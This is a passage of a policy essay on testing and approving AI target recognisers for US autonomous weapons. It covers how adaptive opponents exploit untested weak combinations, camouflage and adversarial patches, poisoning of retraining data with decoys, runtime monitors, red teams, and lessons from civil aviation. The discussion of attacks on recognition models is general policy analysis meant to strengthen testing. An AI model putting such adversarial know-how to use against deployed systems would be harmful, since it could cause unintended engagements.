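Suppose that officials accept at most one unintended engagement in 100 attack runs. Even if no run goes wrong, testers need about 300 independent runs to be 95 percent confident that the system meets this limit. Covering four countermeasures, three landscapes and two seasons means testing 24 combinations. Dividing 300 runs among them leaves 12 or 13 for each, enough to rule out only error rates above about 22 percent in any one combination. Testing each combination to the original standard would take about 7,200 runs.

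Pooling the runs would be reasonable if the combinations arose by chance, as weather does. An opponent chooses them. Let *e* be the error rate in combination *c*, and *q* the share of test runs made in that combination. The pooled test estimates the average on the left, but an opponent who learns from experience moves the system towards the maximum on the right:

$$\bar{e} = \sum_c q_c\, e_c \qquad\qquad e_{\max} = \max_c e_c$$

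If the error rate is 0.1 percent in 23 combinations and 20 percent in the 24th, the average is 0.93 percent. The system meets the 1 percent standard, but an opponent who discovers the weak combination can make one attack in five go wrong.

Testers can save effort by having a red team find the worst combination first and then measuring the error rate there. Adaptive attacks, which have broken many published defences, work the same way. This approach gives strong evidence about the countermeasures the red team thought of, but none about others. A mathematical certificate also covers untried alterations, but only within limits that paint and nets exceed.

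In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the US Air Force, a National Academies expert committee found that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating attacks in operations and that defences trained on known attacks do not work against novel ones. It also found that researchers do not understand well how such attacks affect people and AI working together, which matters for any weapon whose approval relies on an operator.

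Van Etten's patch detector found most of the patches it had not been trained on, so the finding on novel attacks is slightly too strong. For approval, the two patches it missed matter more than its average performance, because an opponent would pick those.

The committee was less worried about attacks that need full access to a model, which it considered unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary security. But it recognised that an attack designed on one model may work on another, and that an opponent can use camouflage without any access to the model. The war in Ukraine has since provided examples of such camouflage, so good network security would not settle the main question about target recognisers.

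### Testing offices and their tools

Two kinds of testing support an approval. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its specification. In operational testing, soldiers use it in conditions as close as possible to war. An independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing. Under the directive, it sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, including any changes made to them after the main operational test, and judges whether the programmes it oversees have met those standards.

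The National Academies committee found that the Air Force could not yet test AI as rigorously as it tests other weapons. According to Federal News Network, the committee stressed that other federal agencies have the same difficulty. Guidance has since improved. The department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing of AI in February 2025. Its AI office has also funded a set of free testing tools, one of which extends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the attack library that GARD's testbed drew on. These tools make it easy to run known attacks on image files, but they can't replace physical tests such as flying a drone over painted vehicles.

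In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the independent office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The administration's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026. The bill would write the review process into law and make this office responsible for checking that systems work against adaptive opponents. As reported, the draft leaves out the 2023 qualification about realistic and practicable countermeasures, so a much smaller office could have to carry out a harder test.

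The White House memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials may classify those methods, so they could exist even if none have been published.

### Approval after retraining

Approval before fielding suits a weapon that stays the same, but a recogniser has to change when its targets do. Under the directive, testers must show before fielding that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms or the expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. The directive gives no test for deciding whether striped paint, for example, is a substantial difference or a minor one.

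The delay can be costly. Retesting and approval add *V* days to the *R* days that a defender needs to respond to a new disguise. If the opponent changes disguise every *P* days, the earlier formula for the share of time in which a disguise works becomes

$$\text{share} = \min\left(1, \frac{R+V}{P}\right).$$

With the earlier figures of 21 days to respond and 90 days between disguises, 30 days of retesting raises the share from 23 to 57 percent. With 69 days or more, the approved model never catches up. The department says little in public about how its reviews work, so any value for *V* is a guess, but a full two-stage review seems likely to take more than a few weeks.

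Skipping the retest is also risky, because an update that fixes one weakness can open another. Training on reflecting points, for example, made a radar network worse against pixel attacks. Only a test under both the old and new conditions will reveal the new weakness.

The directive provides for testing after changes by looking for new "operating states" and changes in how the system moves between them, and testing those. This suits hand-written software. But a recogniser that searches, tracks and attacks has the same three states after retraining, even though it may now label different objects as lorries. Testers who looked only for new states would find no change. The department knew of the wider problem by 2023, when its operational testing office sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study that covers "continuously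 evolving systems".

Retraining also lets the opponent influence the model. The National Academies committee notes that data collected in operations may include material the opponent has manipulated, and calls this an inherent trade-off of learning from such data. For example, if an army strikes decoys and records them as destroyed launchers, the opponent would have corrupted the training data without breaking into any system. Reviewers therefore need to check the new training labels as well as the new model's scores.

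Developers could avoid the delay under the existing directive, because a modified weapon needs a new review only if it falls outside what officials approved before. They could ask officials to approve a range of expected changes, such as new paint on known types of vehicle, together with a standard retest that every update must pass. The directive already favours automated testing where feasible, and software could rerun thousands of stored images overnight. The images would need regular replacement, because developers who see the same test after every update will gradually tune their models to it.

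### Limits, monitors and red teams

If testing cannot cover everything, officials can restrict where and how a system operates. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for input. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new in 2023. Limiting the area reduces the number of ordinary objects the software can mistake for targets and lets testers concentrate on one landscape, but it does not protect against decoys inside the area.

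Limits on target type are harder to apply. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific group that an operator may select, and excludes a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for them one by one. A recogniser that can tell a tank from a lorry usually can't tell whether a given tank belonged to that formation.

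A monitor is separate software that checks a system while it runs and steps in when the system goes outside set limits. Before a system is fielded, officials must confirm that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment and in the data the system receives. Shaya's check of the viewing angle is a workable example. Paint is harder to monitor for because, as the National Academies committee stresses, models cannot reliably detect that an image is unlike their training data. The committee suggests making the model fail on purpose to see whether the monitor detects the failure, a test that is easy enough to repeat after every update. It also warns that guardrails may make a model less accurate, but its evidence is a chatbot whose developers had changed the model itself, which an external monitor does not do.

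The Senate committee's bill would require records of how a system selected its targets and a central database of failures and near misses. The records and database would help mainly with false alarms, since an overlooked target leaves no report to investigate.

The National Academies committee recommends that red teams and testers work closely together, so that each countermeasure a red team discovers becomes part of the standard test. It also wants the Air Force to study opponents who use camouflage to spoil a model's training or evade the model without ever breaching its networks. DARPA's SABER programme is building such a red team.

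### How civil aviation handles learned components

Civil aviation regulators face a similar question about learned software, such as software that finds a runway in camera images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a roadmap in 2024, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a common standard.

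European applicants have to define the conditions in which a component will operate, such as altitude, light and weather, and show that their training and test data cover them. The guidance assumes that learning stops before approval. The American roadmap likewise separates models that are fixed when they enter service from models that keep learning, which are much harder to approve. An update to a fixed model goes through approval as a design change, which is tolerable because runways don't change to avoid recognition.

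Under the European guidance, applicants should consider security risks specific to machine learning, including manipulated data. But aviation security standards mainly address unauthorised electronic interference and leave out physical attacks such as jamming, so they would probably not cover a misleading pattern painted beside a runway. The safety targets are also expressed as failure rates, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which mean little when an opponent can choose the conditions and repeat them.

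An army could borrow aviation's method of defining conditions and proving that the data cover them, which would have exposed the gap between MSTAR's grassland and a real battlefield. It would have to add a list of countermeasures and keep it up to date. Aviation also has an approver outside the company that builds the aircraft. In the US military, every official who signs an approval works for the department that wants the weapon. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the White House memorandum places accountability within the chain of command and gives external regulators no role.

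### Whether staged approval can work

CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, believes that the department can build a testing framework that follows AI systems throughout their life. There is a good argument for this, since armed forces have long fielded radars and jammers that opponents try to defeat, and have updated them as the opponents changed. Ordinary testing can also find many weaknesses, since it will reveal any attack included in the test that pushes performance below the required level.

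The opposing argument is that officials have to sign a claim that no available test supports. The National Academies findings and the gap between laboratory and field results for recognisers tend to support this argument. Its strongest version is that a test made in March provides no evidence about a disguise that the opponent invents in June.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different approvals. Tests can support a narrow approval that covers specified countermeasures in a specified area and lapses when the opponent does something new, but not an approval to search any road for any military vehicle until further notice. A narrow approval of this kind fits the 2023 wording about sufficient confidence and practicable countermeasures.

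Outsiders cannot tell which kind the department grants. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department hardly more forthcoming. Just Security knows of no report that the US has deployed an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, so reviewers may not yet have had to decide the hardest case.
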